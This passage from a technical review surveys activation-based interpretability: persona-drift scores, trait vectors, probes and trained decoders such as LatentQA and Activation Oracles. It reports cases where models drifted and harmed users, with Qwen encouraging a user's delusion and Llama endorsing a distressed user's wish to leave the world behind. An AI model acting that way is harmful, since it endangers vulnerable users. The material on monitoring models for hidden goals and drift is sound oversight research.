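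An axis built in English also gives misleading scores in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Noise explains little of the Swahili result, since two separate Swahili runs agreed at 0.89. The team also tested the English cut-off below which Lu and colleagues intervene to correct drift. The default persona fell below this cut-off in all 30 other languages, and furthest in those with the least text on the web. A monitor using that cut-off would therefore report drift in a Swahili conversation even when none had occurred. A language model produced the translations and no human checked them, but better translations would have to change the results a great deal for one cut-off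 to work in every language.

### Predicting harmful and odd replies

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether the position on the axis predicts harm. The first turn assigned the model a role and asked an innocent question. They made 2,750 such openings and followed each with 440 harmful requests, one per conversation. The first reply's position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn (r between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate between openings.

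Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, while replies far from it sometimes were and sometimes weren't. For example, the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. The score is therefore better for recognizing conversations that are probably fine than for identifying dangerous ones. Because the experimenters assigned the roles, the correlation doesn't directly measure how risky unplanned drift is.

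The evidence for unplanned drift consists of individual conversations. In one, Qwen's score fell as a simulated user insisted that the model was becoming conscious. By the time the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen was encouraging the delusion. In another, Llama's score fell as it talked with a distressed user, and it eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues chose these conversations to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from them how many conversations with equally low scores remain harmless.

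### The gap where a helpfulness score should be

The Assistant Axis measures how closely a model resembles its default Assistant character, which is different from how helpful it is. The model should score high when it politely refuses a reasonable request, because the refusal is unhelpful but still in character, and low when it plays a pirate who explains long division correctly.

No published study appears to build a score for helpfulness alone from activations and check it against people's judgements of how much the replies helped them. Two papers come close. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) builds a "helpfulness vector" by subtracting the activations of refusals from those of short answers to the same harmless questions. This vector contrasts answering with refusing, so a wrong answer could score as well as a right one. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains probes on small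 models to evaluate supplied answers and finds strong signals about quality, but it tests them on reasoning benchmarks, which have answer keys that many ordinary requests lack, such as those for advice or a draft of a difficult email.

Validating a helpfulness score would require both balanced examples of the kind described earlier and ratings from the people who made the requests. Without such ratings, the best way to estimate how useful a helpfulness score might be is to look at how well scores for other traits have worked.

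### Traits, ratings and choices in games

Games with money can test whether a trait score predicts a model's choices. Sun and Zhang instructed Qwen 2.5-7B to respond to 50 moral dilemmas altruistically and non-altruistically, and built an altruism vector from its replies. The model then played six games, including the Dictator Game, in which it receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. For each reply, the researchers recorded the projection onto the vector, another language model's rating of how altruistic the reply was, and the choice itself.

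When only the instructions changed, the projections, the ratings and the model's behavior mostly agreed. Encouraging altruism raised the projections and ratings and made the model more generous. But instructions to be self-interested gave about the same projections and ratings as no instructions. The model may be self-interested by default, or the vector may capture altruism but not its opposite, in which case a low altruism score is not evidence of selfishness.

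When Sun and Zhang steered the model along its trait vectors, the judge's ratings and the model's choices diverged. In a game about compensating another player for a loss, steering towards altruism tripled the rating but raised the payment by only half. In a trust game after a betrayal, steering towards forgiveness raised the ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step, which the judge rated as very forgiving, and used this to justify sending a cautious sum of around $30.

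Only the amount of money showed that the model had become less trusting. A projection would not have shown this, because adding a vector to an activation automatically raises the activation's projection onto that vector. The score at that layer would have risen as the rhetoric became more trusting.

The games also provide evidence about whose trait a vector represents. Sun and Zhang built a second vector for expecting altruism from others. Steering with it changed the model's predictions about the other player more than steering with the first vector did. This suggests that the model represents its own generosity at least partly separately from other people's.

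### Showing people live scores

Karny and colleagues tested whether ordinary users benefit from seeing trait scores. They computed scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations, one with a standard assistant and one with a chatbot told to be bold and willing to role-play. In the second conversation, some participants saw no scores, some saw a chart computed once from the system prompt, and some saw a chart that changed with every message. Participants then rated the chatbot's traits, and the researchers measured how much these ratings differed from the scores.

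In the first conversation, where nobody saw a chart, talking to the chatbot did not bring people's ratings closer to the scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error for the standard assistant was 0.57 before the chat and 0.63 after it. In the second conversation, both charts reduced the error modestly (by about a third of a standard deviation), and the changing chart did better than the fixed one. Only the people without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot.

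The result assumes that the scores are correct. One participant described the chatbot as very kind and gave it the highest rating for empathy, although its empathy score had been negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues present this as a large error by the participant, who had ignored the chart. But the replies did read as supportive, and the experiment has no independent measure to show whether the participant or the score was wrong. The study does show that people who see the scores come to agree with them more.

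The researchers had validated the scores beforehand using system prompts that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores followed the requested levels closely (R² of at least 0.90 for every trait). The prompts expressed roughly the intended levels, since three people who rated a sample of them were off by about one point on average. This validation did not test whether a score predicts the reply when no instruction mentions the trait. The scores also responded unevenly to user messages. With the standard assistant, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while those designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

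### Comparing trait directions with human ratings

Millions of people have rated the personalities of fictional characters in an online quiz, and their ratings provide an outside standard for those characters' traits. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used 77 million of these ratings, on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For 385 of the scales, they built a direction in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct from replies in which the model acted out the two extremes.

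They first compared how traits relate to one another in the model and in human ratings. If people who find a character kind also tend to find the character forgiving, the model's directions for those traits should be similar. Across about 74,000 pairs of traits, the two sets of relationships correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 after the team removed near-synonymous pairs. The two main dimensions of the model's trait directions resembled intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had found in human impressions decades earlier.

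Scoring individual characters was harder. The team took 256 characters that the model had not played when they built the directions, ran quotations from each through the model, and compared each character's profile of scores with the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33 over all the traits and 0.40 over the 195 that had matched best in the first comparison. The profiles were better than chance for about 95% of characters, but a correlation of 0.33 leaves most of the variation in a profile unexplained. A model may also recognise a famous character from the quotations, which would raise the correlation even if the model did not infer personality from speech.

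The failures all occurred because the directions picked up how the characters speak, while people had rated what the characters are like. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, though people who know the stories see him as a warm companion. Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious and disciplined. A chatbot that sounds warm while giving poor help could get a misleading score for the same reason.

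### A model reading a persona is not a model acting as one

Qwen had not written the lines it processed in the test with quotations, so it would be odd to call the model itself cold because Little John's lines scored that way. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the traits of text a model reads can differ from those of text it writes. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, processed 1,652 replies that people had written to requests for advice on Reddit and similar sites. Its activations for harsh, hopeless replies projected towards roles such as narcissist and provocateur. But when the model gave its own advice in the same situations, about three quarters of its replies were supportive and reassuring.

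They also compared a score taken before the answer with the answer. A linear probe read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the situation called for support, a constructive challenge or practical help, judging by what the human adviser had done. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over the three categories so that guessing would give 33%, next to how often the model's own reply took that approach:

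| Version of the model | Probe before the reply | The model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 65.4% | 30.8% |
| Trained to imitate human replies | 67.8% | 23.4% |
| Trained on selected model-written replies, then for quality | 62.3% | 44.9% |

The probe identified 75% of the cases that called for a challenge, but the standard model gave a challenge in only 5% of them. Ranking the three versions by probe result gave the reverse of their order by reply quality. The version with the best probe result gave the worst replies, because many were cynical or encouraged bad decisions and so fell outside all three categories.

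Much of what the probe detected was the user's situation. A probe on the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers the model starts from, reached 59.9%. So a high score before the model answers can mean that the user's message calls for a certain approach, whether or not the model will take it. To use such a score to predict the model's approach, researchers have to test it against the replies the model then writes.

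### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

Following a score over a conversation also assumes that the direction stands for the same thing at turn 15 as at turn 1. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for truth in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a direction to yes-or-no questions, reading the activation at the answer token. Then they placed the same questions after conversations of different lengths and calculated a margin:

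margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

The margin is positive when the direction still ranks correct answers higher and negative when it has reversed. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving a few examples reversed this direction, and a direction for ethics reversed too. The original direction may have tracked the expected answer instead of the true one, like the honesty vector that responded to obedience. So the team added opposite-day examples to the training data and obtained a direction that still ranked correct answers higher under this instruction.

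The improved direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In another, it discusses its own consciousness. The margin stayed positive on general science questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers also changed. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts stayed at 95%.

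Replaying a script written by another model caused the same reversal, so the model did not need to have written its side of the conversation. When the script had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that the direction follows the role the model is playing, and that the model's underlying knowledge has not changed.

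They tested truth and ethics on a few conversations, and nobody seems to have run the same check on the Assistant Axis or on trait vectors. Lu and colleagues measured the link between the axis and harmful replies over only two turns, so interpreting a low score late in a long conversation means assuming that the link still holds there. The check requires only examples with known labels at several points in the conversation, but the examples have to be about the conversation's topic. General science questions alone would not have revealed the problem with Gemma's truth direction.

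## Training a decoder to answer questions about activations

Unlike a reading vector, a decoder can answer questions about many attributes without new examples for each one. The earliest decoders were ordinary language models without extra training, and their answers depended heavily on details of the set-up. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, instead trained a decoder on thousands of questions and answers. They first released the paper in December 2024 and revised it for ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

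### Reading activations without training

Language models can already answer questions about text in their prompts. Two methods from early 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, make use of this by putting an activation where a word would normally be. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the procedure in a general form:

1. Run the target model on a text and copy the activation of one token at one layer.
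2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is".
3. Run a model on this prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's activation with the copied one.
4. Let the model continue from there, and read what it writes.

Suppose the copied activation comes from the word "France" and the model writes "Paris". The activation must have contained enough information to identify France, but not necessarily anything about Paris, because the model could have supplied the capital from its training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their procedure guarantees only that nothing else from the original text reaches the second run.

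The method can show how a model's representation of a name changes across layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from each early layer of Vicuna 13B and generated a description from it. Layers 1 and 2 gave descriptions of Wales as a country in the United Kingdom, layers 4 and 5 gave descriptions of a royal title, and the first description of Diana herself came from layer 6. This fits the account of attention given earlier.

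The Patchscopes paper also compared its method with linear probes on twelve tasks, each about a different kind of fact, using GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. Patchscopes did significantly better on six tasks and significantly worse on one. For example, it found a country's currency 51% of the time, compared with 18% for the probe. But the comparison favored Patchscopes, because an answer counted as correct if inserting the activation at any layer of the second run produced it within 20 tokens, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing a probe.

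In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) prompt the model to summarise a message and put the activation in place of the message. They tested this on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat with descriptions of text-based games, asking which of two states an object was in. The answers were right about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer the activation came from, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 examples had similar accuracy.

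A model that has started a sentence tends to finish it, whether or not the activation supports the rest. Chen and colleagues give the example of the answer "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", where the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest". To find the unsupported part, they compute a relevancy score for each word:

relevancy = probability of the word with the activation inserted − probability of the word without it

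Both probabilities take the preceding words of the answer as given. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.05 without it, its relevancy is 0.85, so the word depends on the activation. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.80 in both cases, its relevancy is zero, because the preceding words "a popular tourist" already make it likely.

### Why these methods are brittle

Pan and colleagues attribute the problems to a mismatch in inputs. A model's early layers normally receive lists of numbers that represent single words, while an activation from a middle layer represents a word together with much of its context. The early layers have never had to process such an input, so the model may misinterpret it.

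Inserting the activation at a later layer reduces the mismatch but causes other problems. In SelfIE, accuracy was generally higher when Chen and colleagues inserted the activation before layer 20 of 80. They suggest that later insertion leaves too few layers for the information to reach the token where the model writes its answer. In Patchscopes, the placeholder's original activation is still present in the layers before the insertion, and the words the model then writes can attend to it there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect this is why their descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse.

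Small models often fail to follow the question. When Chen and colleagues asked for one of two options, the 7B version of LLaMA-2-Chat gave some other answer 27% of the time, the 13B version 18% and the 70B version 4%. When they chose one of the options, the three models were about equally accurate. The smaller models' activations therefore contained the information, but the method often failed to extract it.

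The wording of the prompt can also affect whether activations appear to contain any information. Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, averaged the activations of scientific papers in Qwen3-4B and inserted the result into two prompts. When the prompt asked for the topic of the document, the model answered that the document was empty. When the prompt introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the continuation contained information about the topic.

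Even with the best settings found, 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. Similarity between outputs and source papers identified the right paper out of 100 in the same subfield only 6% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Averaging a whole document into one activation discards a lot of detail, so this was a harder test than reading a single token's activation.

### Making the LatentQA dataset

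Training a decoder requires activations paired with correct answers, but nobody can tell what 4,096 numbers mean by looking at them. Pan and colleagues solve this by using an instruction to put the target model in the state they want to describe. They then record its activations and use the instruction to write the answers.

Each example has three parts. The control is an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate". The stimulus is the user message that follows, such as "What color is the sky?", and the completion is a reply that obeys the control, such as "It be blue, matey". A question about this example might be "How will the assistant speak?", with the answer "Like a pirate". The control is necessary because without it the model would answer most messages in its usual style, which gives the decoder little to describe.

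The team wrote a few controls by hand and had OpenAI's o1-preview model produce several thousand more. The same model expanded each one into a short dialogue and wrote questions and answers about it. The dataset has 16,732 examples of three types:

| Type | What the control does | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive question answering | Gives the model information, such as a story about space | 8,703 | 52% |
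| Goals | Gives the model an aim, such as using alliteration in its next sentence | 4,670 | 28% |
| Personas | Tells the model to behave like a certain character | 3,359 | 20% |

The instructions told o1-preview to keep the answer out of the user's message. For the goal of asking a paradoxical question, they warned against a message about being fascinated by brain teasers, since it hints at the goal, and recommended one that asks whether the assistant has any interesting thoughts to share. The questions could not reveal the goal either, because the decoder could then learn to guess from the text instead of reading the activations.

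Some questions are about the assistant's behaviour and others are about its implications. In one example, the control is a request for "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" and the user is hesitating over whether to set ambitious goals. One question, a descriptive one, is how the assistant crafts its responses. Another is how it would talk about past difficulties, which the user has not mentioned, and the answer is that it would describe them with an air of superiority. Questions like this second one train the decoder to describe what a model would do in other situations, which is closer to a disposition than to a property of the text.

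However, the answers describe the behavior the instruction calls for, which may not be how the target model would behave. If Llama would have ignored an instruction to be arrogant, the correct answer in the training data is still that the assistant will be arrogant. Pan and colleagues had o1-preview write completions because it followed the controls better than the target model did. They call the dataset "pseudo-labeled" in the conference abstract of *LatentQA*.

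### Hiding the instruction from the decoder

If the decoder received the activations of the control, it could recover the word "pirate" from the activation at that word without learning anything about how the instruction affects the rest of the conversation. This is possible because each layer adds to its input, so a token's activation still contains traces of the word itself.

To prevent this, Pan and colleagues often mask the control, withholding its activations from the decoder. The target model still processes the control, and attention carries its effect into the activations at the user's message. The activations at "What color is the sky?" therefore differ depending on whether the control tells the model to answer as a pirate or a professor.

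The training data combine three kinds of input:

- activations from the control alone;
- activations from the user's message, with the control masked;
- activations from the user's message and the reply, with the control masked.

With the first kind, the decoder learns to describe the content of a prompt. The second kind is the most relevant for predicting a reply, because neither the instruction nor the reply is visible to the decoder. With the third kind, the decoder may be able to get much of the answer from the reply itself, so good results are weaker evidence that it can read anything hidden.

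### Latent Interpretation Tuning

Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the decoder on this dataset. The decoder starts as a copy of the target model, which is Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments, so it begins with the same language ability, factual knowledge and internal format. Pan and colleagues then use a standard technique called LoRA to train a small set of additional weights in the decoder, leaving its original weights and the target model unchanged.

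For each example, the decoder receives the activations and a question, and the training adjusts its weights to make the reference answer more probable. If the tokens of the reference answer are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the loss is:

loss = −log p(a₁ | activations, question) − log p(a₂ | activations, question, a₁) − log p(a₃ | activations, question, a₁, a₂) − …

Suppose the answer is "Like a pirate", with one token per word, and the decoder gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02, or 0.34 per token. Raising the probability of "Like" would reduce the loss the most.

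This loss measures agreement with the wording of the reference answer, so an equally correct answer in different words, such as "In the manner of a buccaneer", would get a high loss. The example answers in the paper are all definite. If the rest of the dataset is similar, the decoder is rarely trained to answer that it can't tell, and it may give a confident answer when the activations contain nothing relevant.

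To choose which layer of the target model to read from and which layer of the decoder to write to, Pan and colleagues trained decoders for 25 combinations and measured the loss on new examples. Reading from layer 15 and writing to layer 0 gave the lowest loss, 1.013. Writing to layer 7 instead was almost as good, at 1.017, while reading from layer 0 and writing to layer 30 was worst, at 1.564. If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, 1.013 corresponds to a typical probability of 36% for each token of the answer.

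Reading from layer 15 fits the earlier finding that middle layers tend to work best, and writing to layer 0 lets all of the decoder's layers process the activation. Putting a layer 15 activation into layer 0 also creates the mismatch that caused problems for the earlier methods, but the decoder can learn to handle it during training.

The team also trained decoders on a quarter and on half of the data, and with Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. More data and larger models both reduced the loss on an evaluation set of 500 new controls.

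### An illustration with an unhelpful assistant

This invented example shows how someone would use the finished decoder. A developer gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct the system prompt "Give vague answers that leave the user's problem unsolved." A user then asks, "How do I descale a kettle?" Suppose the user's message has nine tokens.

1. Llama processes the system prompt and the message. At each layer, attention carries some information from the system prompt to the nine tokens of the message.
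2. The researcher saves the nine activations at layer 15, which contain 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 numbers, and discards those of the system prompt. Llama has not yet written any of its reply.
3. The researcher gives the decoder nine placeholder tokens followed by the question "How helpful will the assistant be?" At layer 0, the saved activations replace those of the placeholders.
4. The decoder writes its answer token by token, choosing the most probable one each time. It might write, "The assistant will be evasive and will not solve the user's problem."

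The researcher can test whether the answer depends on the system prompt by repeating these steps with the same message and a system prompt that asks for thorough help. If the decoder now answers that the assistant will be very helpful, the difference must have come through the activations. If it still predicts an evasive assistant, the researcher learned nothing about this conversation from the first answer.

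Repeating the steps with no system prompt would also be useful. Every persona and goal in the training data comes with an instruction, and most of these instructions are unusual. The decoder may therefore tend to describe an ordinary conversation as unusual, when the right answer is that the assistant will behave as it normally does.

Even an answer that passes these checks can be wrong about the reply. Llama might disregard the system prompt and explain how to use vinegar, and the decoder could still predict an evasive answer, because its training answers came from instructions. The decoder's answer is better evidence of the persona the model has been told to present than of the other three meanings of "helpful" distinguished at the start. Testing whether it also predicts usefulness would require users' ratings of the replies, as would testing a helpfulness score.

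### The hidden-persona test

Pan and colleagues tested whether their decoder could identify a persona from activations on the user's message. They gave the target model the system prompt "Pretend you are" followed by the name of a famous person or fictional character, and then one of five everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The instructions were the same for every persona, so their wording couldn't reveal it. None of the personas appeared in the decoder's training data.

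The team used two lists of 25 names. The easy list mixes fictional characters, scientists and political figures, including Mickey Mouse, Gandalf, Marie Curie and Cleopatra. The hard list contains only scientists and mathematicians, such as Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and Barbara McClintock, so the decoder has to give more specific information to tell them apart. The team asked the decoder about the assistant's persona for the easy list and about the assistant's most famous discovery for the hard list.

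GPT-4 then read the decoder's answer and picked a name from the list. Guessing would be right 4% of the time. If GPT-4 picked the wrong name, the team ran the decoder on another dialogue and added its answer to the evidence, up to five dialogues in total. They tested SelfIE the same way. For a comparison without activations, they asked GPT-4 to identify the persona directly from the user's messages and the target model's replies.

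The trained decoder beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points on the hard list and 2.7 on the easy one, and it beat SelfIE by 77.3 and 76 points. The lead over GPT-4 on the easy list is too small to mean much, since one persona out of 25 is worth 4 points. On the hard list, the replies often fit several scientists. In one example, the model was told to be Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker, which also fits Turing. The decoder's description of the activations pointed more clearly to Shannon.

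The large lead over SelfIE is good evidence that training helps, because both methods had access to the target model's activations. The team repeated the test with smaller Llama models and with Google's Gemma-3-4b. The table shows the percentage of personas identified:

| Target model | Method | Easy list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | Trained decoder | 30 | 12 |
| Llama, 3B | Trained decoder | 96 | 88 |
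| Llama, 8B | Trained decoder | 100 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-4b | Trained decoder | 90 | 80 |
| Gemma-3-4b | Prompting with the dialogue | 76 | 76 |
| Gemma-3-4b | SelfIE | 24 | 16 |

The results improve sharply between 1 and 3 billion parameters. But the decoder is always a copy of the target model, so both get larger together. The smallest model may encode the persona less clearly, its decoder may be worse at reading the persona, or the model may contain less information about the scientists. Testing a large decoder on a small model's activations would help separate these explanations.

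Choosing from a list of 25 scientists also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, since someone investigating an unknown persona would have no such list. A vague answer about heredity is enough to narrow the list to a few scientists, and GPT-4 can then pick the right one.

The test shows that activations on the user's message contain information about a hidden system prompt, and that the trained decoder can put that information into words. It doesn't show that the decoder can predict behaviour, which Pan and colleagues describe as its purpose. The correct answer was the name in the system prompt, and nobody scored the decoder against the model's replies. The test also doesn't cover attributes that no prompt mentions, such as a habit the model acquired in training. Those attributes are often the ones worth looking for, because a developer usually knows the system prompt already.

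### Extracting facts

The second test uses questions about facts, most of which Ghandeharioun and colleagues had also used. The decoder receives activations from a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and has to answer a question such as "What is the currency of the country?" No question of these kinds appeared in its training data. Pan and colleagues averaged the results over activations from the first 15 layers and compared them with linear probes and with their own run of Patchscopes. In the table, the first two columns of results come from the original Patchscopes experiments and the last two from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

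| Question | Linear probe, GPT-J | Patchscopes, GPT-J | Patchscopes, Llama | Trained decoder, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Country a food comes from, or its food | 5.1 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9 | 72.2 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8 | 46.3 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 63.2 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
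| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

Pan and colleagues report that the decoder beat linear probes by 32.2 points on average, but the comparison is unsound. They copied the probe results from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had measured them on GPT-J, while Pan and colleagues' table presents all the results as coming from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two sets of results also average over different layers. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference between the models, and part from the small number of examples available for training the probes. Even so, the probe did better than the decoder on athletes' positions.

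The decoder's average lead over Patchscopes, 38.2 points, is a fairer comparison because the team ran both methods on the same model. But on five of the six questions, Patchscopes scored lower in the team's runs than in the original experiments, which used GPT-J, an older and weaker model. The original scoring rule probably explains some of this, since it accepted a correct answer from any insertion layer. Compared with the original Patchscopes results, the decoder's average lead would be about 18 points, though this again compares results from two different models.

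A more basic problem with testing a decoder on facts is that it may have learned them in its own training. To answer the question about Italy's currency, it only has to identify Italy in the activations and can then supply the euro itself. Pan and colleagues say that the decoder draws on its knowledge of language to answer new questions. A high score therefore shows that the decoder can recover the subject of the phrase and combine it with facts it has learned. It doesn't show that the target model was representing the euro when it read about the World Cup. A later comparison found that a model given only the text could match these results.

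### Whether the decoder invents its answers

Pan and colleagues name two limitations. Their training data contain only three types of control, so the decoder may lack training on other kinds of question. Because nobody knows the true content of an activation, the decoder may also hallucinate, producing a plausible answer with no basis in the activation.

The LatentQA paper gives two reasons for thinking that hallucination is not a serious problem. One is that a decoder that made up its answers could not have done so well on personas and facts. The other is that the decoder can be used to steer the target model towards a described behaviour, which would be hard if the decoder had learned the concept incorrectly.

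The persona results show that the decoder does not always invent its answers. The user's messages were the same for every persona, so the decoder could not have named the right ones so often without information from the activations. But a decoder can identify Shannon correctly and still make up an answer about an attribute that the activations represent more weakly. Testing it on questions with known answers measures its average error rate for those questions, and the rate may be quite different for a question like "Is the assistant hiding a goal?"

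The facts provide less support, because the decoder's own knowledge can fill in much of the answer. A single sentence can also mix information from the activations with what the decoder already knew. If the decoder writes that the assistant is a mathematician who worked at Bell Labs and enjoyed juggling, it may have read "Shannon" in the activations and added the rest from memory. All of it is true of Shannon, but the target model may not have represented the juggling. SelfIE's relevancy score addresses this problem for single words, and the same calculation would work with a trained decoder.

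Mansuri and colleagues also had trouble checking the system. They wanted to include LatentQA as a comparison in their work on scientific papers, but reported that they could not reproduce it from the released code and checkpoint (the file of trained weights). They published no results for it, explaining that results from a broken system would have looked like a failure of LatentQA and made their own method look better.

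They don't say what went wrong. One possible cause is that the released weights differ from those described in the paper. The checkpoint *latentqa_llama-3-8b-instruct*, posted by aypan17 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is listed with a file of 13.6 MB. The paper describes additional weights of rank 32 (a measure of their size) in the attention and MLP parts of the model. For Llama-3-8B, that would be about 84 million numbers, or 168 MB at two bytes each. The posted file may belong to a smaller or earlier version of the decoder. The failed attempt doesn't show that the published results are wrong, but anyone who wants to rely on them would do better to train a new decoder and repeat the persona test than to use the posted one.

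## Broader training data and training without labelled answers

Pan and colleagues took all their training answers from instructions. Later designs also use other sources, such as the text around an activation or the target model's own behaviour. Natural language autoencoders need no answers in their main stage of training, because they learn by describing an activation and then rebuilding it from the description.

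### A million examples for Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a LatentQA decoder with training on several kinds of task, which should help it handle questions unlike those it has trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. For the three open models, they used a million examples, or about 65 million tokens:

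| Task | Typical question | Source of the answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction in Pan and colleagues' dataset | 64,000 |
| Classification | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets | 336,000 |
| Context prediction | Which ten tokens came before this? | The text itself | 600,000 |

The classification datasets cover properties such as sentiment and verb tense, and include Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. The team turned each label into the answer to a yes-or-no question. In two thirds of these examples, the decoder receives a single activation, taken one to five tokens before the end of the text, because with activations from the whole text it could often reconstruct the words and classify those instead. The team varied the position because decoders trained at only one position did badly at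 others.

For context prediction, the team gave the decoder one or more activations from a run of tokens in a web page or chat. The decoder had to write the tokens just before or just after them. The paper gives the maximum length as 20 tokens in one place and 50 in another. The target tokens never overlap with the ones the activations came from, so naming the word at each activation isn't enough. Because the examples need no human labels, their number is limited only by the amount of text available.

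### How the activations enter the decoder

The decoder's prompt contains the number of the layer, a placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the decoder's second layer, the following happens at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here v is the activation from the target model, h is the decoder's activation at the placeholder, and h′ is what the decoder's third layer receives. The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as h.

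If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20, so the formula adds (0, 5) to h and gives (3, 9). It would give the same result if v were (0, 200). Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and rescaling v to the length of h puts them all on one scale. The same decoder can then take other inputs, such as the difference between two models' activations on the same text. However, the rescaling discards any information in the length of v.

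Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the decoder's activations at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of 20 with injection after the first layer and 100,000 with injection after the second. Adding a vector of matched length prevented this growth. The choice of layer mattered less. Injecting after the first layer rather than the second lowered the 70B Llama oracle's results on three tests by 1% to 11%, while the two smaller models had about the same training loss with either layer.

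During training, the activations came from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. The tests used activations from the halfway point. Like Pan and colleagues, the team trained only a small set of additional weights, which reduced the compute needed. Training took about 10 hours for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma on one Nvidia H100 (a data-centre chip), and 90 chip-hours for Llama on the newer H200.

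For the Claude oracle, unlike the open-model oracles, the team trained all of the weights, replaced activations instead of adding to them, read from a single middle layer, and had the oracle predict only earlier tokens. Differences between its results and theirs may therefore come from the training method as well as the target model.

### What each dataset added

To see what the broader data contributed, Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained decoder with decoders trained on system prompts alone, on system prompts and classification, and on all three tasks. They tested each decoder on new classification questions and on models fine-tuned to hold information that the prompt doesn't contain. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

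Accuracy sometimes stayed low despite the gains. For one test, the team fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. The oracle received activations from a sentence that gave only a person's name, and had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. In Claude, it reached 35%, but the narrower mixtures did about as well. The fine-tuned models could answer open questions about the biographies correctly over 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when the team rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions. So their activations may not encode the facts in a form that any method could reliably extract.

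Adding a dataset makes the training data both larger and more varied. To separate the two effects, the team trained two Qwen3-8B oracles on 400,000 examples each. One trained only on system prompts and classification, while 60% of the other's examples were context prediction. The second did better on most measures, even though it had trained on far fewer questions and answers. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, so variety and quantity both help.

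Training on the full mixture also made the results less dependent on the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. In a test of identifying which gender a Gemma model assumed its user had, the decoder trained on system prompts alone scored 91% at the best learning rate but only 65% at the next best. The full oracle's scores were stable across almost all the rates tried.

Training on broader data did not stop the oracle from guessing confidently. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

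### Better questions and the model's own words

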